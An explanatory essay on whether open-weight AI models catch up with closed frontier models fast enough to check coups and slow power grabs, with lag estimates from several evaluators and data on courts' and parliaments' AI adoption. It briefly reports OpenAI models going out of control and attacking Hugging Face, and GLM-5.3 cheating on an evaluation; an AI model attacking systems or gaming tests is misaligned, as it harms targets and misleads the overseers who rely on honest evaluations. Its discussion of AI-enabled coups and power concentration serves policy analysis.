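# How Fast Power Grabs Take Hold and How Fast Open AI Models Catch Up

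## What is being compared, and why does the timing matter?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service. Some people count on open-weight models as a check on anyone who might use AI to seize or keep power, even though the best of them trail the best closed models by some months. Whether that check would work depends partly on speed, because power grabs happen at very different speeds. Soldiers can occupy a capital overnight, while an elected leader may spend years weakening the courts. Open models can help to stop a power grab only if they become good enough, and reach the people who need them, before it becomes hard to reverse.

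### Weights and services

A modern AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Its developer sets them through training, in which the model processes enormous amounts of text and other data and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the output. The finished weights are stored in files. Anyone with those files and enough computing power ("compute") can run the model without asking the developer. They can also train it a little further for a particular task, which is called fine-tuning.

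Having the weights is less than having everything. Open-source models come with the software and an account of the development process, so that others can reproduce them, whereas the makers of open-weight models usually keep that process to themselves, according to The National's *Nvidia, Microsoft and IBM among companies endorsing open AI models* (2026). A university that downloads an open-weight model can therefore adapt it but cannot easily build its successor. The money is an obstacle too. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, puts the full cost of training a new frontier model in the billions of dollars. (The frontier is the highest capability that any AI model has reached at a given date.)

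With a closed model, the weights stay on the developer's machines. Users send requests over the internet, and the developer can monitor and filter the traffic, change the model or cut users off. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in favour of openness, grants that this control is useful for suspending unauthorised users such as the Chinese army. But the developer has the same control over everyone else. Konwinski describes a policy under which Anthropic, the company that makes the closed Claude models, could secretly give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic dropped the policy after criticism. Konwinski objected mainly to the company's assumption that the decision was its to make, and less to the decision itself.

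An incident in July 2026 shows the difference. Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable models, was under cyberattack from OpenAI models that had gone out of control. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, Yacine Jernite, told CNBC that staff first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's Fable 5 but failed because the model's guardrails did not recognise them as the defenders. He said they switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and contained the attack "very quickly". This is Hugging Face's own account, and the company has a stake in open models. Still, Z.ai did not have to approve the use and could not have stopped it.

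Nobody can take a released model back from a criminal either. The risks of open release, especially misuse, are debated separately.

### The claim that open models check concentrated power

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that performed nearly as well as the leading American models. Reports followed that officials in Washington were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July a group of 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and IBM, responded with an open letter, which Microsoft published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By 3 August more than 270 had signed, including Google, Amazon and OpenAI. Anthropic was the most prominent holdout, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

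The signatories argue that few organisations can afford to train an advanced model, but many can build on one that somebody else has released. If many do, developers, cloud companies, chipmakers and sellers of applications all face more competition, which the signatories wrote keeps the gains of AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands." Customers who run their own copy can also keep their data and avoid depending on a single supplier. Relying on a few closed models, they argue, creates a small number of points at which everything can fail and "leaves critical technology in the hands of a few providers".

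All of this concerns markets and security. The signatories did not discuss coups, courts or elections, and they offered no measurements of how far open models had spread power in any sense. Many of them also benefit commercially from open release. Nvidia sells the chips that run downloaded models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out the computers. The letter is good evidence of what a large part of the industry wants from Washington, but much weaker evidence that open models would restrain a would-be autocrat.

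Other writers had already extended the argument from markets to politics. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) warns that restrictions would leave the most powerful technology to groups rich enough to train it or unscrupulous enough to steal it, and that such groups "could become more powerful than any state." The AI Frontiers commentary describes a milder outcome, "digital feudalism", in which workers, small firms and public agencies must rent tools they depend on from a handful of companies. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 blog post whose author calls himself neutral on the issue, similarly suggests that open weights could decide whether people live as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs".

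Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group would still find it hard to take over a country if everyone had access to AI systems with powerful military, strategic and hacking skills, because "different actors could keep each other in check." On this view, the danger comes from exclusive access. For example, an opposition party, an auditor and a newspaper that each have a strong model can notice what a ministry with a strong model is doing, and respond.

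Releasing weights is one way to spread access, but Forethought's researchers would not spread every capability. They would share strategic and general intellectual capabilities widely, give hacking capabilities first to those who protect critical systems, and keep military capabilities from the public, with several government bodies overseeing them. Access to models also doesn't determine who commands robots, so a head of state with a robot army loyal only to him would have an advantage that downloading a model would not cancel.

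In the reply that Anthropic published on 27 July 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that open weights strengthen competition, at least for some uses, and give customers more control. But he disputed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. This matters for politics as well as hacking, since a model that helps a reporter trace a payment can also help a ministry write propaganda. Fortune (2026) reported that he has also said open models only partly address the concentration of economic power, because training and running them still takes compute. Anthropic sells closed models, so Amodei's interest is opposite to Nvidia's. But the pro-openness commentary in AI Frontiers makes a similar point about compute: if progress keeps requiring more and more hardware, only a few well-funded firms will be able to build frontier models, and those firms may stop giving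 them away.

It is hard to say how much weight to put on any of this. Researchers at CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, observe that the effects of open models are often ambiguous or difficult to quantify, and that people tend to fall back on whichever concern they already put first, such as the distribution of power.

### The timing objection

Even if equal access to AI does let people check each other, open models provide that access late. A president might fill the highest court with loyalists, put a friend in command of the army, and close or buy the main newspapers before an open model matches the one the government has been using. A lawyer could then use the open model to draft an excellent petition, but the judges reading it would owe their posts to the president. A reporter could use it to trace stolen money but would have nowhere to publish. The model's analysis can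 restrain a ruler only if someone with independent authority is willing to act on it, so an open model may provide no check if it arrives after the ruler has captured the courts, the armed forces and the media.

Forethought's researchers likewise write that the safeguards they recommend must be in place by the time AI can meaningfully help a coup. They see a real risk that a powerful leader would remove many of these safeguards while seizing power.

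A sharper version of the objection is that if AI systems come to do most AI research, progress could speed up so much that a delay of a few months would leave an enormous gap in capability. In the discussion under *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t…*, a post that faults forecasts of this kind for leaving out open models, one commenter held that a year's delay during such a period "means irrelevance". The post's author replied that many AI researchers do not find this obvious, and reported reading widely without finding a serious empirical or theoretical defence of it. In response, the commenter cited only the research behind one forecast of very fast progress. This version therefore rests on a contested prediction, while the simple version relies only on the ordinary observation that captured institutions stop working as checks.

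### The kinds of power grab

A power grab is an attempt to gain or keep control by escaping the checks that would normally limit it. Checks on a government include courts, parliaments, elections, a free press and officers who refuse unlawful orders. Checks on a company are rivals, regulators and customers who can leave.

A coup is an illegal, overt attempt by the military or other state elites to unseat the sitting executive. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough when they could keep other forces from intervening. In a self-coup, a leader already in office seizes extra powers outside the constitution, such as by dissolving the legislature and ruling by decree. Emergency rule often looks similar but can begin lawfully, since many constitutions let a government suspend ordinary limits in a war or disaster.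 It becomes a power grab when the leader invents the emergency or keeps the powers after the emergency ends.

Executive aggrandizement is slower. An elected leader removes checks step by step, often legally. A governing majority might enlarge the constitutional court and appoint the new judges, then rewrite the rules for broadcasters, then redraw electoral districts. Each step may have a precedent somewhere and a respectable reason, so opponents find it hard to agree on when to raise the alarm. Forethought calls this process backsliding and adds that in extreme cases it ends in an executive coup.

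A company can dominate a market simply by selling the best product, but it is entrenched only if its position persists after the advantage that created it has gone. Forethought describes how a leading AI developer might become entrenched by using a temporary lead to buy up more chips, lobby for restrictions on competitors or even sabotage them.

Some cases would not fit any of these descriptions neatly. Zershaaneh Qureshi reports that Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, thinks power could concentrate without a coup. In that scenario, elections, laws and the threat of strikes would still formally exist but lose their effect, because an elite with very capable AI would no longer need other people's cooperation. It would be hard to say when such a takeover began.

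### Three lengths of time

Lag is the time between a closed model reaching a capability level and an open-weight model matching it. If a closed model can first find a certain class of software flaw in January and an open one can first do so in July, the lag for that skill is six months. Astral Codex Ten puts the overall lag at about six months too. The blog's author finds this reassuring because it gives the owners of closed models time to prepare for whatever open ones will make possible. Anyone worried about those owners seizing power would see it as a head start for them. Insiders get a longer head start because, as Forethought points out, companies use models internally for months before selling them.

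Adoption time is the time between a tool becoming available and an institution using it in its work. Hugging Face switched to a downloaded model during an attack. A court registry might get the same model on the same day but need a year to budget for it, review its security and train clerks.

Consolidation time runs from the start of a power grab until reversing it becomes much harder than stopping it would have been. Suppose a president begins replacing constitutional judges in January. Until June, the old majority can still strike down the appointments, so opponents need only win a lawsuit. After June, they need to win an election under rules that the new judges interpret. The consolidation time is five months, even though the president's position may keep strengthening for years and may never become completely irreversible.

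The three can go into one rough condition. Count months from the date when a closed model reaches the capability in question. Let *L* be the lag, *A* the adoption time, *s* the month in which the power grab starts and *C* the consolidation time. If the defenders begin adopting the open model as soon as it appears, they are ready in month *L* + *A*, and the power grab has hardened by month *s* + *C*. The open model arrives in time if

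*L* + *A* < *s* + *C*.

If the lag is six months and adoption takes another twelve, both invented figures, the defenders are ready in month 18. They are about 15 months too late for a coup that starts in month 3 and succeeds within three days, but they have almost three years to spare against a leader who starts in the same month and needs four years to succeed.

The sum can make the defenders' position look worse or better than it is. An institution that already runs an older open model may need only days to swap in a better one, which makes *A* much smaller. Defenders also need only the capability their task requires, which may be well below the frontier. If soldiers seize a television station with rifles and no AI, the lag between closed and open models hardly matters compared with whether the people who might resist had anything useful available that night. But the condition also assumes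 that the defenders have the hardware to run the model and are still free to use it when it arrives.

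## How far behind the frontier are open models today?

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) put the strongest open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December 2026. Other estimates from the same year range from about two to ten months because they use different tests and counting methods. These estimates measure from a closed model's public release, so they leave out the months when only its developer could use it. Most also assume that the user has the hardware to run a very large model.

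### Subtracting the dates

The basic way to measure the lag is to find the earliest closed model that scored at least as high as a given open model and subtract the release dates. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies this method to the Intelligence Index, a single score that the firm Artificial Analysis computes from several benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them). Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, scored 51. The earliest closed model to score at least 51 was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released on 5 March, so the lag is 103 days, or 3.4 months.

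An open model can trail the frontier by only a short time and still be clearly less capable. When GLM-5.2 was released, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60 on the same index.

The lag also grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model, so it is smallest on launch day. Raschka used a related scale, the Progress Index, which keeps scores comparable over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on it, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. Nobody released a better open model in the next 29 days, so by 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days.

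The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier on the same date. An agency whose rules forbid Chinese models would have faced a lag of about six months, compared with three for other agencies.

All these figures measure backward, giving the age of the closed model that today's best open model equals. Someone who fears a government with today's best closed model wants to know how long an open model will take to equal that one, which nobody can measure until it happens. The backward figure is a poor guide to this if a closed model has just made an unusually large jump. The online analysis *how far behind are open models* instead sets score thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart. It measures the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open model crossing it. OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September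 2024, crossed several thresholds that the open DeepSeek R1 crossed on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. The average leaves out thresholds that no open model has crossed yet.

### Counting in months and in points

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In October 2025, it estimated that open models had lagged the frontier by an average of three months, or about seven index points, since January 2023. For 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found an average lag of four months, or eight points. The extra month is weak evidence of a trend, because the earlier average covers almost three years and the later one only five months.

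Epoch calculated the four-month lag day by day. For each date, its researchers took the best open model available and found the most recent day on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The scores are uncertain. The open model Kimi K2.6, for example, has an estimated score of 151.6, with a range of 148.4 to 159.3, which is wider than the whole score gap between open and closed models. Epoch therefore resampled the benchmark results many times, recomputed the scores each time, and counted the open model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples.

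That rule is generous, since an open model can lose 95 of 100 comparisons and still count as level. When Epoch required the open model's central estimate to be strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months.

We can check this using the eight-point gap. Epoch's trend estimates put the frontier's progress at 14 to 15 points a year. At 15 points a year, gaining eight points takes 8 ÷ 15 × 12 = 6.4 months, and at 14 it takes 6.9. Epoch's 90% interval for the gap is 7 to 11 points, which gives a range of 5.6 to 9.4 months. Epoch also compares the eight points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

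The four-month figure is the time since closed models were last at a level that the open model could plausibly match. The 6.4-month figure is the gap in points divided by the yearly trend, which gives the time the frontier would need to cover that gap at its average speed. The two would agree if the scores were exact and the frontier rose smoothly. Most of the disagreement seems to come from the 5% rule, because the strict version gives six months, close to 6.4. Six months is the better planning figure for someone who needs an open model that has actually reached a given level, rather than one that might have.

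### Tests that developers cannot see in advance

In May 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated a longer lag, about eight months behind the frontier, for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model released a week earlier. On the tests DeepSeek chose, the model appeared to be about two months behind.

CAISI borrowed its statistics from school examinations, where a pupil's ability has to be inferred from questions of unequal difficulty. Each model *i* has an ability θ*ᵢ* and each task *j* a difficulty δ*ⱼ*, and the model solves the task with probability

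*p* = σ(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*).

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI fitted the abilities to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points, close to GPT-5 from August 2025, while GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On CAISI's scale, 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 had more than twelve times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task.

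DeepSeek trailed GPT-5.5 by much more on some tests than on others. On three sets of competition mathematics, it scored 96% or 97%, against 96% to 100% for GPT-5.5. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, it scored 44% against 78%. On the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, it scored 46% against 79%. The eight-month estimate therefore depends heavily on how much weight these harder tests are given.

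Some of CAISI's choices are open to question. Abstract reasoning counts for a fifth of the total, but ARC-AGI-2 was the only test of it among the nine that CAISI reported for DeepSeek. Outsiders cannot rerun PortBench, and CAISI estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from a subset of the tasks. A commenter on *how far behind are open models* pointed out that CAISI's ARC-AGI-2 scores for closed models were lower than the official ones (63% against about 69% for Claude Opus 4.6), and a reply called mixing the two sets "not ideal" because the settings differ. CAISI says it averages the scores differently. The difference lowered the closed models' scores too, so it is not an obvious source of bias against DeepSeek.

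CAISI's defence is fairly good on the other points. It committed to its tests before it saw any results, ran the model on servers it rented, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to rule out a faulty installation. Nobody in this exchange has shown that eight months is wrong for the abilities CAISI tested. It is less clear that those abilities represent AI capability in general.

*How far behind are open models* makes a broader comparison, covering 17 benchmarks and about 110 threshold crossings, and its results point in the same direction as CAISI's. Open models trailed by roughly eight to ten months on the eight private benchmarks, whose questions are not openly available, and by four to six months on the nine public ones. The gap is probably smaller on public benchmarks because their questions leak into training data, or because developers tune their models on very similar tasks.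 Epoch suspects that open developers do this more aggressively, and warns that its four-month estimate may therefore be too low.

Other errors could make the estimate of eight to ten months somewhat too high. People who run private tests on Chinese models often rent them from outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, which may have raised closed models' scores there.

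The analysis speculates that the gap is wider still for work outside any benchmark, because large closed developers learn from more paying customers and more varied data. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) give a little evidence for this. The open Kimi K3 outscored Claude Fable 5 on their own set of tests, but their firm, SemiAnalysis, still preferred Fable for daily work. They attribute this partly to the software Anthropic has built around Fable, which doesn't come with Kimi's weights.

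CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) puts the model about six months behind the frontier at release, down from eight months in CAISI's previous estimate. It rates GLM-5.2's overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Z.ai had placed its model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, both much newer than GPT-5.2. On PortBench, which Z.ai could not have trained on, GLM-5.2 scored about 42%, no better than DeepSeek V4 Pro. The tests CAISI lists for GLM-5.2 no longer include ARC-AGI-2, so the shorter lag may reflect a better model, a different set of tests or both.

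### Hacking skills, short tasks and long ones

Governments have measured hacking ability most closely. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in July 2026, puts open models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from the six to ten months the institute measured for models released between January and September 2025.

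The range of four to seven months comes from two kinds of test. In the first, AISI gave each model 70 separate tasks in areas such as finding software flaws and breaking encryption, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. In the second, each model had to carry out whole attacks on simulated company networks unaided. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. On average, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before GLM-5.2.

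AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks and cannot tell whether a stalled model lacked a particular hacking skill or failed to keep track of a long plan. If open models are worse at following long plans, the longer lag would matter to an auditor who wants a model to trace money through thousands of documents. But AISI tested only hacking and warns against extending its results to other abilities. There is also contrary evidence from Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, which campaigns for open models. It compared models by the length of task they complete half the time and found a lag of about 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

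In its July assessment, CAISI agreed with AISI that GLM-5.2 was similar to Opus 4.6 at hacking. Epoch later built a hacking version of its index, on which the newer GLM-5.3 led the open models in October 2026. Barry put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

In April 2026, Anthropic's closed Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had ever seen. AISI said its lag estimate could not predict whether open models would repeat these jumps. By 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks on its own. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. Their finding does not show that GLM-5.3 is as capable as the closed models, but it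 suggests that an open model gained the same general kind of ability within about five months.

A model can also get right answers on such tests without using the skill being tested. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an evaluation by the security firm Irregular in which GLM-5.3 sometimes did this.

### Whether the gap is closing

Published trends contradict each other. On the Intelligence Index, yaroslavvb found that the lag peaked near ten months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and has since shrunk to between 2 and 3.5 months. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and find that open models caught each era's first closed leader in half the time it took in the era before. In the reasoning era of 2024 and 2025, they took 8.5 months. In the current era, when models act as agents on long tasks,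 Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. AISI also found that the lag in hacking has narrowed.

In *how far behind are open models*, by contrast, the lag was smallest around January 2025 and has since grown on both public and private benchmarks. Epoch's averages rose slightly. In June, Dborin (2026) showed in *Prediction* that the result depends heavily on the choice of test. He fitted a straight line to the Intelligence Index results, which projected that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026, but when he did the same for 18 benchmarks, the average lag stayed almost flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka found a lag of 93 days using the related Progress Index.

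The trend in the gap also depends on which model it starts from. DeepSeek V3 trailed by 9.8 months on yaroslavvb's count, and DeepSeek R1, released less than four weeks later, trailed by 4.3 months on the count in *how far behind are open models*. The trend will usually fall if it starts with V3 and rise if it starts with R1. Scores for older models add noise, because yaroslavvb's index applies today's hard tests to models from 2023, and those models fail most of them.

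A reasonable central estimate is that open models trail the frontier by four to six months in general ability, counted from public release. For unfamiliar or demanding work, eight to ten months is a sensible allowance. This evidence does not support a plan that relies on the lag disappearing. Whether the lag would hold if AI greatly accelerated AI research is a separate question.

### The developer's head start

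Cloutier and colleagues put numbers on the time that developers have a model to themselves. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it. For Anthropic's Mythos they assume that training ended in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before the release of Fable 5 in June. They raise these delays to argue that safety testing has not artificially shortened the recent lags, since long delays are nothing new. For the question of who could misuse a model first, the delay adds to the lag. If *P* is the lag from public release and *I* is the time during which insiders already had the model, the full lag is

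*L* = *I* + *P*.

Raschka dates Fable 5's release to 9 June, and an open model had passed its score by 4 November at the latest, when Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. The public lag *P* was therefore at most 148 days. If the 114 days are right and Mythos was already as capable as Fable 5, people inside Anthropic could have had that ability for as long as 262 days, or about eight and a half months, before anyone could download a model that matched it.

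This is a rough upper figure because Cloutier and colleagues guessed when training ended, and a model may need more work after training before it is useful. Epoch notes a related bias. Leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models, so its index cannot include the unreleased ones. If a company never releases a model, there is no public date from which to measure the lag.

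Developers give some outsiders access in between. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders of important software, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with it, according to Fasano and colleagues. The company chooses who gets this early access, and it might not choose a newspaper investigating it or a court hearing a case against it.

### The hardware

Published estimates of the lag compare the best open model with the best closed one, regardless of the hardware the open model needs. Kimi K3's files take up about 1.56 terabytes. Mozilla's configuration for running it lists 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that do the calculations. vLLM, a common program for running models, needs at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips to run it, and several machines to serve many users. Split across eight chips, the weights alone would take up 195 gigabytes on each. Mozilla's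 report describes the model as open but not runnable by most people who have the files.

Smaller open models can run on smaller machines, but they score lower. In Mozilla's chart, as Tom's Hardware describes it, the best open model that fits on one server scores 52.6 points, 10 below the top score, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor (GPU) scores 40, 23 below the top. Tom's Hardware notes that these gaps are larger than the four-month lag suggests.

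CAISI ran GLM-5.2 with each weight stored in 8 bits instead of 16, which halves the memory needed for the weights. The model's results on two tests still matched Z.ai's published scores, and Z.ai seems to serve the compressed version to its customers.

An institution can also rent the machines, as CAISI did. Using the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that one long network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with roughly $85 with the closed Claude models. Renting makes the user depend on a cloud company again, but if one company cuts them off, they can take the same weights to another.

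Open models that run on an ordinary computer take longer to catch up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer GPU match frontier performance within a year. A local newspaper that only trusts a machine in its own office might therefore wait up to twelve months after a closed model's release for an open model that matches it, while a well-equipped university waits four to six. The estimate is more than a year old, and that page has no newer one.

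For some jobs, an older level of ability is enough. A programmer commenting on *how far behind are open models* had access to both Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.6 27B, an open model with only 27 billion parameters, and sometimes chose the smaller one. It automated the dull parts but was limited enough that the programmer had to keep reading and understanding the code.

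## How long do courts, parliaments, newsrooms and civil services take to put AI to use?

Once an open model is available, an institution still has to approve it, find machines to run it on and train people to use it. This has often taken large public bodies much longer than the four to six months by which open models trail the frontier. The US House of Representatives rolled out a chatbot for its staff 27 months after it restricted ChatGPT. In December 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release, only two of 110 US federal judges in a survey said they used AI to draft documents filed in cases. Institutions seem to move much faster when they only have to replace a model they already use.

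### Individual, permitted and core use

Published figures for AI use vary widely, partly because they measure different things. A clerk who asks ChatGPT to explain a statute is an individual user, whether or not her employer knows. Use is permitted once the institution has approved a tool and decided what information staff may enter into it. It becomes core use when the institution relies on AI for its main work, such as writing judgments or examining bills.

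Individual use of AI would be some help to these institutions during a power grab. A clerk could use it to summarise a 300-page emergency decree overnight. But she would be breaking the rules if she gave sealed evidence to an unapproved tool, and a judge would have trouble defending a ruling that relied on the tool's output.

### Courts

People who work in justice systems began using AI quickly. In a 2023 survey, 44% of these "judicial operators" already used tools such as ChatGPT for their work, but only 9% said their organisations had issued guidelines or provided training (UNESCO, 2024). The survey drew more than 500 responses from 96 countries, according to ITU's *The Future of AI in the Judiciary*. UNESCO circulated draft guidelines for courts in 2024 and launched the final version in December 2025, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals*.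 The guidelines alone therefore took about two years, before any court had adopted them.

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 US federal judges in December 2025. Of the 112 who replied, 61.6% had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. One in three allowed their staff to use AI, a fifth formally prohibited it, and about a quarter had no official policy.

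Few of the judges used AI for the core of their work. Thirty per cent used it for legal research, but only two judges (1.8%) used it to draft documents filed in cases, and the same number used it to make decisions. Fifteen of those who said "I don't use AI in my work" had earlier named AI tools they did use, including three who used them weekly. Even a careful survey can therefore be off by several percentage points on something as basic as whether a judge uses AI.

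Judges who are interested in AI, or comfortable admitting that they use it, may also have been more likely to reply. The choice of sample can skew the results even more. Every judge in a National Center for State Courts survey used generative AI, but the researchers had picked early adopters, according to Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*.

We know least about the courts most relevant to a power grab. Jaitley and colleagues left out the Supreme Court because a sample of nine would have been too small to be informative, and only six appeals judges replied. Their survey also provides little evidence about open models. All 12 AI tools they listed were commercial services, and when they invited judges to name others, nobody mentioned a model that the court ran itself.

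### Parliaments

Far more parliaments than judges say they use AI, mainly because a parliament counts as a user if any part of it uses any tool. In preliminary data, 88% of parliaments said they used AI, according to *Implementing AI in parliaments* (2026), a summary of a May 2026 meeting held by the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the worldwide organisation of parliaments. A parliament's IT department often fills in the questionnaire, according to IPU's *World e-Parliament Survey* (2025), so the answers describe institutions better than the people in them. Officials at the meeting said much of the use was informal and undeclared. Some members of parliament were buying AI tools with their allowances, outside any contract the parliament had checked.

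In early 2026, 27 of 36 European parliaments and chambers had developed or adopted AI tools, four were considering it and five had no plans, according to the *45th Bi-annual Report* of COSAC, the conference of European Union parliaments' committees on EU affairs. Eighteen used AI to draft or summarise documents and 14 used it for translation, but only five used it to analyse legislative proposals. A few others used it to sort amendments or tag documents.

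The UK Parliament's trial of Microsoft Copilot shows why permission to use AI can take so long. The full version of this AI assistant can search a user's emails and files. Late in the trial, it emerged that the way Copilot uses document-sharing links might have shown people material they were not supposed to see, including papers protected by parliamentary privilege. Parliament paused the rollout to check old permissions, according to *Experimentation with and governance of use of AI within the UK Parliament* (Davies, 2026), written by the Clerk Assistant of the House of Commons. Parliament now aims to have 1,000 active users by April 2027, more than three years after Copilot came out.

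### The US House of Representatives, 2023 to 2025

The US House began restricting ChatGPT in June 2023, when it banned the free version and allowed staff to use the paid one only for "research and evaluation", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024). House administrators then looked for gaps in their rules, listed more than 200 possible uses and set up an advisory group, which more than 200 staff from over 120 offices had joined by December, according to the Committee on House Administration's *Flash Report* (2023), a series of four monthly updates. The House was already using AI to draft replies to constituents, summarise long documents and polish the text of bills. The committee thought that ChatGPT might be allowed in normal work as soon as 2024.

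On 29 March 2024 the US House of Representatives banned Microsoft Copilot after its cybersecurity office concluded that the tool might leak House data to cloud services the House had not approved. The chief administrative officer, Catherine Szpindor, ordered Copilot removed from all House Windows devices, as Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Copilot Use Banned in House Amid AI Data Concerns* (2024) confirmed the same day. The ban applied to the commercial version, and her office said it would assess a government version once Microsoft had one.

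House technical staff started testing Copilot in June 2025. On 17 September the Speaker, Mike Johnson, announced that the House would deploy it, starting with early adopters and leadership staff that month and continuing through November. Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025) reported that the House could hand out up to 6,000 one-year licences. FedScoop's *House staffers will have access to Microsoft Copilot this fall* (2025) reported that AI companies were by then offering their services to the US government for $1, and that the House was reviewing those offers too. Price can't have been much of an obstacle any more, at least for the first year.

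Testing and rollout took about five of the 29 months between June 2023 and November 2025. Most of the remaining time seems to have been spent writing rules, settling security objections and waiting for an acceptable product.

The House took 27 months to adopt AI (June 2023 to September 2025). If the adoption time *A* is 27 months and the lag *L* is six months in the rough condition *L* + *A* < *s* + *C*, the defenders are ready in month 33. If open models matched closed ones on the day of release, the defenders would not be ready until month 27. For an institution that starts from nothing, shortening adoption therefore matters far more than closing the gap between open and closed models. Much of the House's delay came from doing this for the first time. A legislature starting today could be faster because it could copy other people's rules.

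### Civil services, newsrooms and businesses

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that US federal agencies had adopted AI faster and more widely in recent years, but that a handful of large agencies accounted for most of the adoption. It drew on agencies' lists of AI projects, data on federal jobs and interviews with government technologists. The polling firm Gallup found that federal and state employees had rapidly taken up AI over two years, though they still trailed workers in the leading private industries.

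Businesses had many of the same worries at first. When the House banned Copilot, many companies were also blocking consumer chatbots for fear of leaks, Axios reported at the time. Many were buying or considering business versions, whose suppliers promised not to train future models on their data. The House eventually did something similar, adopting a version with stronger legal and data protections. A company's managers can usually make that decision themselves, and competition gives them a reason to hurry that the House doesn't have.

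Newsrooms probably face fewer formal obstacles than courts or ministries. An editor can approve a tool without a public tender, and a reporter can try one right away. The main constraints are likely to be money, the duty to protect sources and the risk of publishing something false. If so, a small paper that relies on its own computer would wait longer for a good enough open model than a court with a proper data centre, but could then start using it within days. The court could spend years deciding what its clerks may do with its model. These are inferences from how newsrooms and courts are organised, and a good survey of newsrooms could overturn them.

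### What an open model changes

COSAC asked 33 European parliaments about the main challenges of using AI, and 26 named accuracy or reliability, the most common answer. One American judge told Jaitley and colleagues that a law clerk had tried using AI to write a legal memo, and that ten of the 11 cases it cited were fake. Open models make this kind of mistake too. Judges were more likely to use AI built into legal research services, which can check citations against a database of real cases. Westlaw's AI tools were the most widely used, by 38.4% of judges. Open models come without such a database, so a court would have to connect one.

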